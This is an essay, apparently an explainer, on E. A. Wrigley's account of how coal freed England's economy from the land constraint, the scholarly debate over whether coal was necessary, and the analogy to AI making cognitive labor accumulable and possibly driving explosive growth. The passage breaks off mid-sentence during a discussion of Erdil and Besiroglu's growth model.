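# Wrigley's organic and mineral economies as an analogy for AI and economic growth

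## Wrigley's account of how coal freed growth from the land

E. A. Wrigley (1931–2022) was a British historian at Cambridge, best known for reconstructing England's population history from parish registers. He also proposed an energy-based explanation of the Industrial Revolution, the long change through which England, and then much of the world, escaped the poverty in which most people had always lived. Before coal, people got nearly all their food, raw materials, heat and motive power from plants. Because plants need land, a country's land limited how much its people could produce, and coal let England grow past that limit. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue similarly that scarce human thinking holds back growth today, as land once did, and that AI could remove this limit as coal did. How far the comparison holds depends on Wrigley's claim, which is narrower than the textbook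 account that coal and steam started modern growth.

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), Wrigley thought that explaining how the Industrial Revolution began mattered less than explaining "why it did not come to an end". Economies had grown before, but each time the growth itself had caused the slowdown that followed, so faster growth should only have ended sooner. In a summary of the book for VoxEU, an economics site, Wrigley complained that historians had written a great deal about how the Industrial Revolution started and neglected why growth continued.

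The growth statistics give some support to his choice of question. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per head rose 87% between 1760 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts revised this to 29% in 1985. The lower figure leaves little sudden acceleration to explain, as Wrigley (2003) pointed out in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, a British Academy lecture. Even a slow rise is puzzling, though, because by the early nineteenth century the English population was growing at about 1.7% a year, enough to double in just over forty years, in a country where farmers had long since occupied the land. On all earlier experience, output per head should have fallen a long way.

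### Land as the limit

Wrigley called the older kind of economy an *organic economy*. It got almost all its food, raw materials, heat and motive power from plants grown on its land, either directly or through animals that ate them. Woolen cloth and leather shoes were made from those animals' fleeces and hides. Iron and pottery also depended on plants, because the ore and clay came out of the ground but the furnaces and kilns burned wood or charcoal.

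Wrigley took his explanation of why growth was limited from the classical economists, who divided the inputs to production into labor, capital and land. Labor and capital can increase, but the supply of land is fixed, and it has to provide grain for people, fodder for horses and oxen, wood for fuel and building, and fiber for cloth. Producing more wool, for example, takes more pasture, which leaves less land for crops or trees. Once farmers have settled the good land, they can raise output only by farming worse land or by working existing fields harder. Either way, each extra worker and each extra pound of investment adds less than the one before. Wages and profits fall, and lower profits weaken the incentive to invest. Better techniques can delay this for a while.

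Adam Smith took falling interest rates as a sign that an economy was nearing the limit of its growth. Borrowers will pay high rates for capital when profitable investments are plentiful, and rates fall as investors use up those opportunities. Wrigley notes that in Smith's day the English government borrowed at 3% in peacetime and the Dutch government at 2%, while private borrowers with good credit paid 3.5 to 4.5% in England and 3% in Holland. Smith thought both countries were approaching their "full complement of riches", the state in which wages and profits are both low and a country can advance no further, and he judged Holland to be closer to it because it was richer.

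David Ricardo described the mechanism in 1817. While good land is abundant, wages can rise, but better-fed people have more children, and the larger population brings wages back to their usual level. Farmers then turn to poorer land, or put more labor and capital into land they already farm for a smaller return. Laborers still have to eat, so after rent is paid, wages make up a growing share of what remains and profits a shrinking one. Ricardo thought this was permanent because it followed from "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land". John Stuart Mill still worried about it in the mid-nineteenth century, and extended it to manufacturing because factories also got their materials from the land.

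Smith favored markets and secure property, and expected them to help a country make the most of its land, but he thought growth would then stop even under good government. Wrigley (2010) likewise held, in the book's closing chapter, *The industrial revolution and energy*, that poverty before coal came from the nature of organic economies, though oppression and bad laws could make it worse.

Wrigley restated the land limit as a limit on energy. All production and transport use energy, and in an organic economy nearly all of it comes from photosynthesis, by which plants turn sunlight into growth. The resulting ceiling on yearly energy use is called the *photosynthesis constraint*. Wrigley put rough numbers on it in *The Path to Sustained Growth* (2016). The sunlight that reaches England and Wales in a year carries about as much energy as 16 billion tons of coal. Plants capture perhaps 0.35%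 of that, or the equivalent of 56 million tons. Even this figure is far too high for the real England, which had moors and steep hillsides, left much of its plowland fallow every year, and in Elizabethan times had crop yields only a fraction of those used in the estimate.

Relying on muscle for work wasted much of the energy that plants captured, because people and animals used part of their food to stay alive. A man needs at least 1,500 kilocalories a day to survive. If he eats 2,500, he has 1,000 left for work, and if he eats 3,500, he has 2,000, so 40% more food doubles the work he can do. A poor diet reduces it just as steeply. The same is true of horses and oxen.

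Hunter-gatherers never came near the ceiling because they used so little of what grew around them. The ceiling limited what Wrigley called an *advanced organic economy*, one that trade, specialization and better farming had made productive but that still depended on its land. England after 1600 was a very successful example. According to Wrigley, output per farm worker about doubled between 1600 and 1800, and a farm workforce of roughly constant size kept feeding a population that more than doubled. This success brought the economy closer to the ceiling. Land was becoming what economists call the binding constraint, the input whose scarcity limits output at a given time, so that adding other inputs helps less and less.

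### A yearly flow and a buried store

Sunlight arrives as a flow that hardly varies from year to year, and an organic economy depends on the share its plants capture each year. But some plants store energy for longer than a year. Wrigley compares a hayfield, which holds one summer's growth, with a stand of mature timber, which holds about a century's. A reckless heir could therefore get rich immediately by selling his great-grandfather's oaks, but he could do so only once.

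Peat holds thousands of years of plant growth, and the Dutch had plenty of it. They burned it in their breweries, brick kilns, and salt and sugar refineries, and had the most successful economy in Europe for much of the seventeenth century. But peat could not sustain their economic growth indefinitely. In *E.A. Wrigley and the Riddle of the World* (1997), Alan Macfarlane quotes Wrigley's calculation that English coal mines in 1700 already yielded at least three times as much heat as Dutch peat. The Dutch cut a little over 1.5 million tons of peat a year, and a ton of peat gives half the heat of a ton of coal. Dutch growth stalled in the later seventeenth century, and the share of the Dutch living in towns of 5,000 or more people fell from about 34% in 1700 to under 30% in 1800.

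Wrigley's argument relies heavily on the Dutch case. The Netherlands had markets, towns, capital and excellent farming a century before England did, yet its growth still stopped, much as Smith expected. Wrigley infers that England kept growing because it had something the Dutch lacked.

Coal seams hold the plant growth of millions of years. Wrigley calls an economy that draws most of its energy from such underground stores a "mineral-based energy economy", or *mineral economy* for short. Its output can rise much faster than any forest grows, without taking land from anyone else. Wrigley had already recognised this in his article *The Supply of Raw Materials in the Industrial Revolution* (1962), where he also noted the drawback that every mine runs out, whereas a forest can yield wood forever. In 2016 he called long-term dependence on such a store perilous, and by then he was concerned about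 the climate as well as exhaustion.

The switch to coal also changed how growth in one part of the economy affected the rest. In an organic economy the feedback was mostly negative, so growth caused changes that slowed further growth. As the population grew, for example, people plowed more marginal land, which lowered output per worker and made further growth harder. With coal, the feedback was more often positive, because growth led to changes that supported further growth.

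Wrigley uses transport as an example in his 1962 article. Grain and timber come from thousands of square miles, so any one road carries little traffic and nobody can recover the cost of improving it. Coal comes out of a few pitheads and travels in bulk along a few routes. Carrying it overland doubled its price within five miles of the mine, so mine owners and merchants had a strong reason to dredge rivers and dig canals, and they shipped enough coal to pay for the work. The canals made coal cheaper, more people burned it, and the added traffic justified more canals.

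### Heat first, motion much later

An organic economy gets its heat from wood and its motion from muscle. Coal replaced wood long before it replaced muscle, and Wrigley's account depends on distinguishing these two changes.

Coal could easily supply heat where something solid separated the fire from the product. Salt makers boiled brine in metal pans, which kept coal smoke from spoiling the salt, and coal-fired pans were commonplace before 1600. Householders put up with the dirt because coal was cheap, although builders took a long time to develop a chimney that burned it well and cleared the smoke. By the end of the seventeenth century, the coal trade from the Tyne to London and other ports took up about half the tonnage of the English merchant fleet. Brewers, brickmakers and glassmakers also switched to coal. Iron took longest because impurities pass from the coal into the metal. In the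 early eighteenth century, ironmasters got furnaces to run on coke, which is coal baked to drive off those impurities, but some branches of the trade still needed charcoal near the end of the century.

None of this helped pull a plow or turn a millstone. People and animals did that work, and a working horse ate the produce of about five acres. An England with unlimited coal and no steam engine would have run into the land limit again through its demand for fodder.

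The first steam engines, which turned heat into motion, wasted nearly all the energy in their fuel. They were worth using at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing and they pumped out water. This was another case of positive feedback, since drier mines produced more coal. Paul Warde, in *The organic economy* (2024), puts James Watt's engine at about 40 horsepower. He dates engines that could turn a wheel to the years after 1780, and these led to the factory and the locomotive.

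Even then the change was slow. Wrigley (2016) says in the chapter *Energy consumption* that coal supplied almost nothing but heat until the end of the eighteenth century. Muscle remained the main source of motion until the early decades of the nineteenth, so England still relied on its land to feed the people and animals that did the work. He would call the Industrial Revolution accomplished only once steam engines could do a very wide range of jobs. That puts its completion around the middle of the nineteenth century, when railways took over from horses on land.

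### The energy figures

Wrigley's table of energy use in England and Wales, which he reproduced for VoxEU, covers three centuries. The version below combines some of his columns and adds coal's share. The figures are yearly averages in terajoules. One terajoule is roughly the heat in 35 tons of coal.

| Period | People and draft animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Total | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
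| 1561–70 | 35,960 | 21,490 | 750 | 6,930 | 65,130 | 11% |
| 1600–9 | 40,620 | 21,810 | 1,090 | 14,540 | 78,060 | 19% |
| 1650–9 | 53,780 | 22,200 | 1,780 | 39,060 | 116,820 | 33% |
| 1700–9 | 60,110 | 22,480 | 2,350 | 84,000 | 168,940 | 50% |
| 1750–9 | 63,370 | 22,560 | 4,110 | 140,810 | 230,850 | 61% |
| 1800–9 | 76,100 | 18,540 | 13,760 | 408,680 | 517,080 | 79% |
| 1850–9 | 117,890 | 2,240 | 26,060 | 1,689,100 | 1,835,300 | 92% |

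Total energy use rose 28-fold and coal use more than 240-fold. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, decades before the usual date for the start of the Industrial Revolution. Energy from muscle never falls in the table, and it grew by more than half between 1800 and the 1850s, while coal use quadrupled, so steam added to the work of people and horses more than it replaced them.

The supply of firewood barely changed for two hundred years. No one recorded it at the time, so historians at the Cambridge Group for the History of Population and Social Structure estimated it from the area and productivity of woodland, the length of hedgerow that people cut for fuel, and the number of trees they could lop and let regrow. Campop (2025), the group's own account, reports that the supply rose slowly to a peak in the middle of the eighteenth century. So a loss of trees did not cause the switch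 to coal. Warde rejects the idea of a timber famine and argues that coal replaced wood because a miner could deliver more energy than a woodcutter and coal was cheaper.

The figures allow a rough test of what England would have had without coal. Suppose everything else in the table had happened anyway. Energy from all the other sources rose from about 58,200 terajoules to 146,200, or 2.5 times. The population of England rose from 3.04 million in 1561 to 16.73 million in 1851, or 5.5 times. Energy per head would then have fallen by about 54%. (The population figures leave out Wales and the energy figures include it, so the result is approximate.)

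This comparison slightly understates what the organic economy could supply, because people gave up firewood only when they had coal to replace it. If firewood is restored to its 1750s peak, the fall is about 48%. But almost half of the non-coal energy in the 1850s was the food people ate, which they could hardly do without. If we exclude food and keep firewood at its peak, the energy left for all other purposes falls by nearly 60% per head. Without coal, England would probably have had a smaller population, as Malthus would have predicted, rather than the same number of people with less heat. Either way, population and living standards would not have grown together.

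Wrigley often measured coal by the area of woodland needed to supply the same heat. Two tons of dry wood give about as much heat as one ton of coal, and an acre of woodland yields about one ton of dry wood a year without being depleted, so he reckoned two acres for every ton of coal burned in a year. The conversion rate varies between sources. *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of the 2010 book, gives 15 million acres as the woodland needed to match Britain's coal in 1800. Macfarlane quotes Wrigley's estimate that output was then about 15 million tons, so the review's figure implies a rate closer to one acre per ton. The German historian Rolf Peter Sieferle used one hectare per ton, or nearly two and a half acres.

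By the 1850s, England and Wales had too little land to replace their coal with wood at either rate. Wrigley put their coal output at about 3 million tons a year around 1700, and the table has coal use growing twentyfold from then to the 1850s, which makes about 60 million tons. Replacing that much coal would take 60 million acres of woodland at one acre per ton, or 120 million at two, and England and Wales have about 37 million acres in total. Sixty million tons is also slightly more than the 56 million that Wrigley allowed for all the energy plants could capture across the whole country under ideal conditions.

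Wrigley's favorite example was iron. Making a ton of bar iron with charcoal took about 30 tons of dry wood. If trees had covered 30,000 square miles of Britain, well over a third of the island, their yearly growth would have been enough to make only about 650,000 tons of iron. That was too little for railways and steel ships, however clever the engineers or free the markets.

### How the argument developed

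Wrigley gave the fullest early statement of his account in *Continuity, Chance and Change* (1988), which began as a set of lectures. In its *Introduction* (1988), he called the book a short, programmatic review that he could write before doing most of the empirical work. The "continuity" in the title is the long improvement that England shared with the Netherlands, which he described in *The advanced organic economy* (1988), a chapter on the sort of growth Adam Smith had in mind. The "change" is the move to coal, the subject of *The mineral-based energy economy* (1988). Wrigley measured that change by what people could reasonably believe. Malthus had been able to argue with conviction that a life of toil was almost inevitable, but by Marx's day output was plainly growing and the question was who would benefit from it.

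Good farming and busy markets did not have to lead to a mineral economy, and in Holland they did not. England became one by chance, because it had coal near the surface and within reach of water. As late as the early nineteenth century, Wrigley thought, it was still reasonable to fear that England would end up like Holland.

In a review of the book, the economic historian Rick Szostak (1989) asked why Wrigley counted the organic phase as part of the Industrial Revolution at all if it had so little causal connection with what came after. He also objected to the dates, since the English had mined coal on a large scale for centuries before incomes rose appreciably.

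In his 2003 lecture, Wrigley reasonably argued that an early jump in growth was never likely, using a calculation from the economic historian Joel Mokyr. If a modern sector makes up 10% of an economy's output and grows at 4% a year while the rest grows at 1%, the modern sector takes 74 years to match the rest in size. Even then, the whole economy grows at only 2.5%. Coal could therefore have removed the barrier to growth long before anyone noticed a change in the growth rate. This makes the claim harder to test, because for a century or more the main evidence for it is the absence of a slowdown. Economic historians disagree about whether coal was what prevented one.

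The 2010 book centered on that missing slowdown and supported the argument with the energy figures and a longer comparison with the Netherlands. Wrigley acknowledged that he mentioned law, political institutions and science only in passing, because he saw no way to weigh them against energy. The 2016 book is broader. He organized it around negative and positive feedback, wrote more about population, towns and transport, and continued the history until England lost its lead. While coal provided only heat, wood was cheaper in most of continental Europe, so there was little reason to switch. Wrigley argued that this reason to keep using wood disappeared once steam engines could turn coal into motion, and that the advantage England had built up over two centuries was largely gone by 1914.

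## Whether coal was what the Industrial Revolution needed

People who say that coal caused the Industrial Revolution may mean any of three things: that land limited growth before coal, that growth could not have lasted without coal (coal was *necessary*), or that having coal was enough to start an industrial revolution (coal was *sufficient*). Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

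In his 2010 book, Wrigley called the switch to coal "a necessary condition for the industrial revolution", but the economists Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014) note in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* that he did not think it a sufficient one. It would be hard to argue that coal was enough, since the English lived on top of theirs for centuries before they industrialized. China also had coal, but it was in the north and northeast, far from the country's most dynamic regions on the southern coast. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz considers this distance a crucial reason why Europe industrialized first. So even in an account that makes coal central, it had to be near people who could use it.

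### How tightly land held wages down

The best recent evidence on the land limit comes from *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), in which Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Productivity here means how much the country could produce from given amounts of land, labor and capital. The estimates rely mainly on population figures and the real wages of unskilled building workers.

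Before 1600, wages and population in England moved in opposite directions. The population grew between 1250 and 1300, and wages fell. Plague then halved the population by 1450, and wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly what they had been in 1300. If people had learned to produce more in the meantime, the same number of workers should have earned more.

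In the simplest version of the model, the wage is

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)ᵅ

where A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how heavily production depends on land. The larger α is, the faster wages fall as more people work the same land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death, which killed so many people that little else could explain the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s. They got 0.70, which means that doubling the population would cut wages by nearly 40%. This is Ricardo's mechanism with a number attached. When they added capital to the model, land had a weight of 0.54 in production, and capital and labor had 0.23 each.

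They found no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The last figure looks small for an industrial revolution because they allowed the weight of land to change after 1760, and that weight fell to 0.29 by 1860. They inferred the fall largely from rents, which rose only modestly even though fast growth in population and capital should have made a fixed supply of land much more expensive. When they kept land's weight constant instead, they needed productivity growth of 16% a decade to explain the same wages. Much of the apparent burst of invention was therefore the economy coming to depend less on land, as Wrigley had said.

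The model does not include coal, however. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute land's declining weight mainly to steam and cite Wrigley's energy table as evidence, but they did not measure the connection. Wrigley's own population research has the same gap. In 1981 he and Roger Schofield used 404 parish registers to reconstruct England's population history, and found that population growth stopped pushing up food prices around 1800. Wrigley explained the change by coal, but the historian Turnbull (2021) points out in *Energy, history, and the humanities* that their model had no energy data.

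Imports are another possible explanation, since food and fiber from abroad would also have held down English rents. Pomeranz estimated that in 1815 Britain's colonies gave it the equivalent of up to 30 million extra acres, twice the area of woodland that he estimated coal replaced. Wrigley replied that Britain's access to so much sugar and cotton was a sign that coal had already enlarged its economy. Imports and coal use were growing at the same time, so it is hard to tell who was right. But these imports only moved the demand for land overseas, whereas coal reduced it.

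### Growth before steam

Productivity growth that started around 1600 cannot have come from steam engines. Bouscasse and colleagues' simplest model gives only a 60% chance that growth began before 1640, but it almost certainly began well before steam engines supplied much power. They suggest possible causes including Henry VIII's sale of monastery land, skilled refugees from the continent, printing and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

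This is less of a problem for Wrigley than for the textbook account, because he always held that an advanced organic economy could grow for a long time. Coal may also have helped before steam, because people were already burning more and more of it for heat. The physicist Richard Jones makes this case in Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, citing an estimate that steam engines used only a tenth of England's coal even in 1800. The productivity figures can't show how much coal fires contributed. Bouscasse and colleagues assumed that land's weight was constant before the 1760s, so any land people saved by burning coal instead of wood would count as higher productivity.

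Their model does give some idea of how far growth could have gone if land had stayed as important as before. In the version that allows for changes in days worked, land starts with a weight of 0.49. At that weight, steady productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles wages, after which population growth cancels any further gain. Growth of 6% a decade quadruples them. At land's 1860 weight of 0.22, the same 6% raises wages 19-fold.

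Wages also reached these ceilings slowly. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. An organic economy could therefore have a golden age lasting generations, as the Dutch did.

### Looking for coal's own effect

Fernihough and O'Rourke tested coal's importance more directly. Nobody has regional output figures that go back far enough, so they used the sizes of European cities between 1300 and 1900 (2,180 cities, according to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*). If coal mattered, cities near coalfields should have started growing faster than others only after people had the new coal-burning technologies.

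In the published version of their study, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) found no relationship between coalfields and city growth before 1750, but cities near coalfields grew substantially faster afterward. This result could be misleading if people searched for coal mainly around cities that were already doing well. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore also used cities' distance from rocks of the Carboniferous period, when much of Europe's coal formed, because a city's success cannot affect the age of the rocks near it.

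In their 2014 version, Fernihough and O'Rourke calculated that coal explained around 60% of the growth of European cities from 1750 to 1900. This is not the same as 60% of economic growth, because a town on a coalfield may have grown partly by attracting workers and factories that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. They accept that some readers will not count city sizes as a direct test of coal's effect on growth. The method also misses much of the benefit of coal shipped long distances. London, for example, burned enormous amounts but was far from any coalfield.

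Stern, Pezzey and Lu (2020) tried to explain why inventors turned to coal in *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*. Their model of Britain from 1560 to 1900 has one sector that makes goods using wood and another that uses coal. Each employs workers and its own types of machine. The model assumes that the amount of wood never changes, while coal is available in any quantity at a fixed price. These assumptions roughly fit the price records, since charcoal became much more expensive between the early seventeenth century and the late eighteenth while the price of coal stayed fairly steady.

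Inventors in the model develop whichever machines will earn them more. Their choice depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good can replace another in production. Stern and colleagues set it above one, so goods made with coal can readily replace goods made with wood. Inventors then favor the sector with the more plentiful fuel. As the population grows, each worker has less wood, more inventors work on coal-using machines, and growth speeds up. Earlier models mostly assumed that coal technology was better or improved faster, but this one does not.

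When Britain instead has abundant wood and slow population growth in the model, inventors keep improving wood-using machines, and the economy settles into the paper's "Pre-industrial Stagnation". Growth stays slow and wood becomes ever more dominant, even though anyone can still buy coal at the same fixed price. In this model, cheap coal is not enough for an industrial revolution without some pressure to use it.

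In an earlier version of their paper, Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) concluded from their alternative runs that plentiful, cheap coal was necessary for Britain's Industrial Revolution, though perhaps not sufficient. The model's design makes this conclusion likely. It has only two fuels, and the supply of one can never grow, so an economy without cheap coal cannot get more energy from other sources, such as waterwheels or imported timber. The runs show that Wrigley's account is consistent, but they cannot rule out other ways of escaping the limit.

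### Could Britain have managed without it?

Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, estimated that coal was worth very little to Britain. Part of their evidence is the rent that mining companies paid landowners for the right to dig, which they put at about 10% of the price of coal at the mine in an earlier draft, *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*.

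Clark and Jacks infer from coal rents that output could have expanded at any time before 1760 if there had been enough demand. If the easy coal had been running out in the 1740s, and deeper coal would have cost far more to dig, the owner of a shallow seam could have waited for prices to rise, and would have leased it immediately only for a high rent. They simulated this case and got rents of about 42% of the price. Actual rents were much lower, so landowners must have expected plenty more coal at a similar cost.

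Clark and Jacks also imagined a Europe without coal, in which Britain replaced all the energy it got from coal with timber imported from the Baltic. Fernihough and O'Rourke report that the extra cost in this scenario would have been at most 4% of Britain's national income as late as the 1860s. Clark and Jacks accepted that Baltic timber would have been under strain by then, but argued that the transformation of the textile industry would already have been well under way in the 1820s and 1830s.

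The low rents fit Wrigley's account well, since it depends on people being able to get far more coal without paying much more for each extra ton.

The 4% figure is harder to accept. Replacing the coal of the 1850s with wood would have taken more land than England and Wales have, and nobody knows what Baltic timber would have cost if Britain had tried to buy that much. Stern and colleagues object that the calculation also leaves out how scarcity affects invention. If fuel had been expensive for a century, fewer people would have developed machines that burned a lot of it.

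Coal's small share of costs is also weaker evidence against its importance than it seems. Between 1875 and 1884 the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, and coal was a minor expense only because it was cheap. An input's share of costs is a good guide to how much harm a slightly higher price would do, but not to the harm from losing the input entirely.

Tepper and Borowiecki also give coal a minor role. They estimated how fast Britain's population could grow sustainably, and credit the dramatic rise in that rate during the Industrial Revolution mainly to better technology and the move out of farming. But Pezzey and colleagues note that Tepper and Borowiecki concede coal contributed to the move out of farming, so some of coal's effect may be counted there.

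### Knowledge, wages and determinism

Joel Mokyr considers useful knowledge, the science and technical skill people used to improve production, more important than coal. In his view, Britain used so much coal because it was inventive, and scarce resources are only "a steering mechanism" that affects what inventors work on. Without coal, he argues, inventors would have looked for substitutes. Water, peat and wood could have replaced it for some uses, and people would have used fuel more carefully and made fewer things that needed a lot of it.

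Mokyr supports this with the example of Ireland, where coal cost two to two and a half times as much as in Britain. He calculated that this raised Irish manufacturers' costs by at most 10%, which lower wages should have more than offset, so a lack of coal cannot explain why Ireland failed to industrialize. He makes a similar point about the Netherlands, which could import coal by sea. These are good arguments that a country didn't need its own coalfield. But both countries could import coal, so neither case shows what would have happened if there had been none to buy.

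Water power is the most serious substitute for coal. Andreas Malm, a historian of fossil fuels, argues that Britain still had many unused sites for waterwheels, and that mill owners preferred steam because it gave them more control over labor. That is plausible for cotton, but a waterwheel cannot smelt iron. By the 1850s coal supplied about 65 times as much energy as wind and water together, although the difference in useful work was smaller because steam engines wasted most of their heat. Wrigley maintained that only coal could "produce energy on the scale needed". Mokyr could still be right over a longer period. People now generate much electricity from rivers and sunlight, although the societies that developed the technology had already grown rich on coal.

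The economic historian Robert Allen argues that coal was essential but not the only cause. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that used more fuel and fewer workers. The same machines would have lost money where labor was cheap or coal expensive, and they spread as engineers made them more efficient. The combination of high wages and cheap coal explains why the inventions came in Britain, which coal alone cannot explain. Allen's theory depends on seventeenth-century growth to produce the high wages, and Bouscasse and colleagues found such growth. Coal matters less for his cotton examples, since workers turned the early spinning jennies by hand and the water frame ran on water. Allen is mostly explaining why industrialization began where it did, while Wrigley was more interested in why it kept going.

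Mokyr also accused Wrigley of environmental determinism. Turnbull examines the related idea of energy determinism, the belief that a society's fuel decides how it develops, in the work of Wrigley, John Nef and Rolf Peter Sieferle. Turnbull begins by saying that all three gave coal a decisive role, but ends by largely clearing Wrigley and Nef of determinism, and puts more of the blame on Sieferle and on people who cite these historians without reading them closely. Wrigley, for example, also gave great importance to marriage, which suggests he did not think fuel decides everything. He argued that English couples put off marrying in hard times and lived in small households, which left them more to spend on manufactured goods. Turnbull argues that energy "conditions rather than determines" history, which is compatible with Wrigley's claim that coal was necessary but not sufficient.

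### What survives

The claim that land limited growth is well supported but somewhat too strong, because an organic economy that kept improving could reach a much higher standard of living and stay there for a long time. The claim that coal was sufficient is wrong.

England probably did not need coal for growth to begin around 1600, or for the first cotton mills. The case that it needed coal for the growth of the mid-nineteenth century, with its railways and cheap iron, is much stronger, because nobody at the time had another source of heat that could expand so far without taking up land. Inventors might eventually have found one, and evidence from a country that had coal cannot rule that out. An argument about AI that relies on coal having been necessary therefore starts from a premise that is probable but not established.

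## The argument that AI could do for thinking what coal did for energy

The argument that AI could raise growth as coal did has four premises:

1. Before coal, the energy that plants could capture from a country's land each year limited its growth.
2. Coal removed that limit, and growth rose and lasted.
3. Today the comparable limit is human labor, and above all *cognitive labor*, which is work done by thinking, such as research, design, planning and management. Investment can multiply machines but not people, at least in the short run.
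4. AI can do this work with chips, data centers and power plants, all of which investment can multiply.

The conclusion is that growth could rise as sharply again. The argument depends on the claim that AI would make labor an *accumulable input*, which is economists' term for an input that investment can multiply. Many who make this argument have *explosive growth* in mind, meaning that world output would grow about ten times faster than it does today, often put at 30% a year or more. At 30%, the world economy would double in under three years.

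### Who argues this way

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote in 2020 that moving from organic energy to fossil fuels removed "a kind of soft ceiling on growth". "Organic" is Wrigley's word, but Garfinkel credited the point to Vaclav Smil, Ian Morris, John Landers and Jack Goldstone. He was discussing whether the Industrial Revolution broke with earlier history, which affects how much anyone can learn from it about AI.

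The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in notes on a history of energy, explicitly compared AI labor to coal and human labor to charcoal. He also noted that coal took a long time to affect growth, and suspected that AI might too. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) makes a looser comparison, that AI could do for cognitive work what engines did for physical work.

The economist Anton Korinek puts the argument in terms of which input is scarce. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes three ages with three formulas, where Y is output, A is technology and F stands for some way of combining inputs:

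- Malthusian age: Y = A · F(T, L)
- Industrial age: Y = A · F(K, L)
- Age of human-level AI: Y = A · F(K, L + M)

In the Malthusian age, land (T) was scarce and people (L) were plentiful. In the industrial age, investment could multiply capital (K) but population grew slowly, so labor became the scarce input and wages rose about 20-fold. In the third age, machines (M) can do anything a worker can do. Most of the argument depends on adding M to L, which means that a machine can replace a person one for one in every job, including physical ones. Korinek assumes that capable robots will follow soon after human-level AI. He also credits technology in general for the escape from the limits of land, so his version draws more on Malthus than on Wrigley.

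The fullest version of the argument is *Explosive growth from substitution* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong by ParrotRobot, the pseudonym of an engineer who builds AI systems. It relies on the finding by Bouscasse and colleagues that English production came to depend much less on land after 1760. In ParrotRobot's account, towns and early industry grew from 1600 to 1800, but land held them back. Around 1800, steam let people substitute coal for land, so growth took off. The years from 1970 to 2022 would then resemble the period before 1800, with a growing software industry in an economy that still depended on labor.

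The post also proposes a test. Low rents showed that England had come to depend less on land, and a fall in the *labor share*, the part of income paid to workers, would show the same about labor today. ParrotRobot wants to measure this share across AI's whole supply chain. A chatbot takes almost no labor to answer a question, but people still design its chips, build its data centers and run the power stations that supply them. Growth would stop depending on labor only if AI services came to make up most of the economy and their whole supply chain paid little of its income to workers.

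ParrotRobot knew of no serious attempt to measure this, and admitted that the overall labor share had not fallen much in the 2020s. Trammell and Korinek (2023) mention a similar check in a later revision of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. One of them examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little sign of an approaching explosion.

Garfinkel, Patel, Korinek and ParrotRobot all make their case without citing Wrigley. ParrotRobot comes closest to him, by way of Bouscasse and colleagues.

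### What the argument loses if coal mattered less

The AI argument requires coal to have raised growth by removing a limit, while Wrigley's requires only that coal kept growth from stopping. A closer parallel to his claim would be that AI could keep growth from slowing as populations stop growing and new ideas become harder to find. That would be very valuable, but growth would remain far below 30% a year.

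If England could have kept growing without coal, through imports, waterwheels and better machines, the argument would lose its main example of one new input letting a whole economy grow past its limit. In the model by Pezzey and colleagues, cheap coal alone was not enough to transform the economy, and the same might be true of cheap AI labor for a long time.

If Wrigley's account of coal were wrong, the premises about labor and AI would be unaffected, since they concern the present. Some rival histories even support them. If Joel Mokyr is right that useful knowledge mattered more than coal, then AI that does research would add directly to that knowledge.

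Another rival history gives coal no special role. The economist Michael Kremer proposed that growth accelerated over a very long period because larger populations had more ideas, and those ideas let the land support still larger populations. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) rely partly on this history in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They argue that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century because population growth slowed, so extra output no longer led to enough extra people, and that AI workers would restore this feedback because extra output could buy more of them. Garfinkel compared Kremer's account with the idea of a sudden break in growth. He leaned toward the sudden break but thought the data on long-run growth were too poor to decide between them.

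Someone who doubts the story about coal can still accept the conclusion about AI, but only on economic grounds. The economics is mostly about the conditions needed for fast growth.

### Why a fixed input slows growth

A standard formula shows how a fixed input holds back the others:

Y = A · Kᵃ · Lᵇ · Tᶜ

The letters mean the same as in Korinek's formulas. The exponents a, b and c add up to one and give each input's weight in production.

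In an organic economy where land has a weight of 0.3, doubling both capital and population on the same land multiplies output by 2⁰·⁷, or 1.62. Twice as many people share that output, so output per head falls by 19%.

In a modern economy where land hardly matters and capital has a weight of 0.35, doubling capital while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 27%, because there are too few people to make good use of the new machines. If AI can do everything the workers do, investment can double both capital and labor, and output doubles too.

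When the number of workers is fixed, each round of investment adds less output than the one before, and growth eventually stops unless technology improves. If AI could do the work of people, investment alone could keep the economy growing without further inventions or population growth.

The economy need not grow quickly, however. Suppose that people save and invest 25% of output each year, that all capital (now including AI workers) is worth three times yearly output, and that 5% of it wears out each year. New investment then adds 25/3, or 8.3%, to the capital stock each year. After subtracting wear, the stock and the economy both grow by 3.3% a year, about as fast as the world economy grows now. With the same capital ratio and rate of wear, 30% growth would require investing 105% of output, which is impossible.

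Being able to accumulate labor is therefore not enough for explosive growth. Each dollar of capital also has to produce far more than it does now. That could happen if AI workers were very cheap, machines became much cheaper to build, or technology improved much faster.

### Cheap AI workers and cheap machines

Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap AI workers would have to be. Their model has no technological progress at all. Investment buys either ordinary capital or AI workers, and labor has a weight of 0.7. They found that growth exceeds 30% a year if

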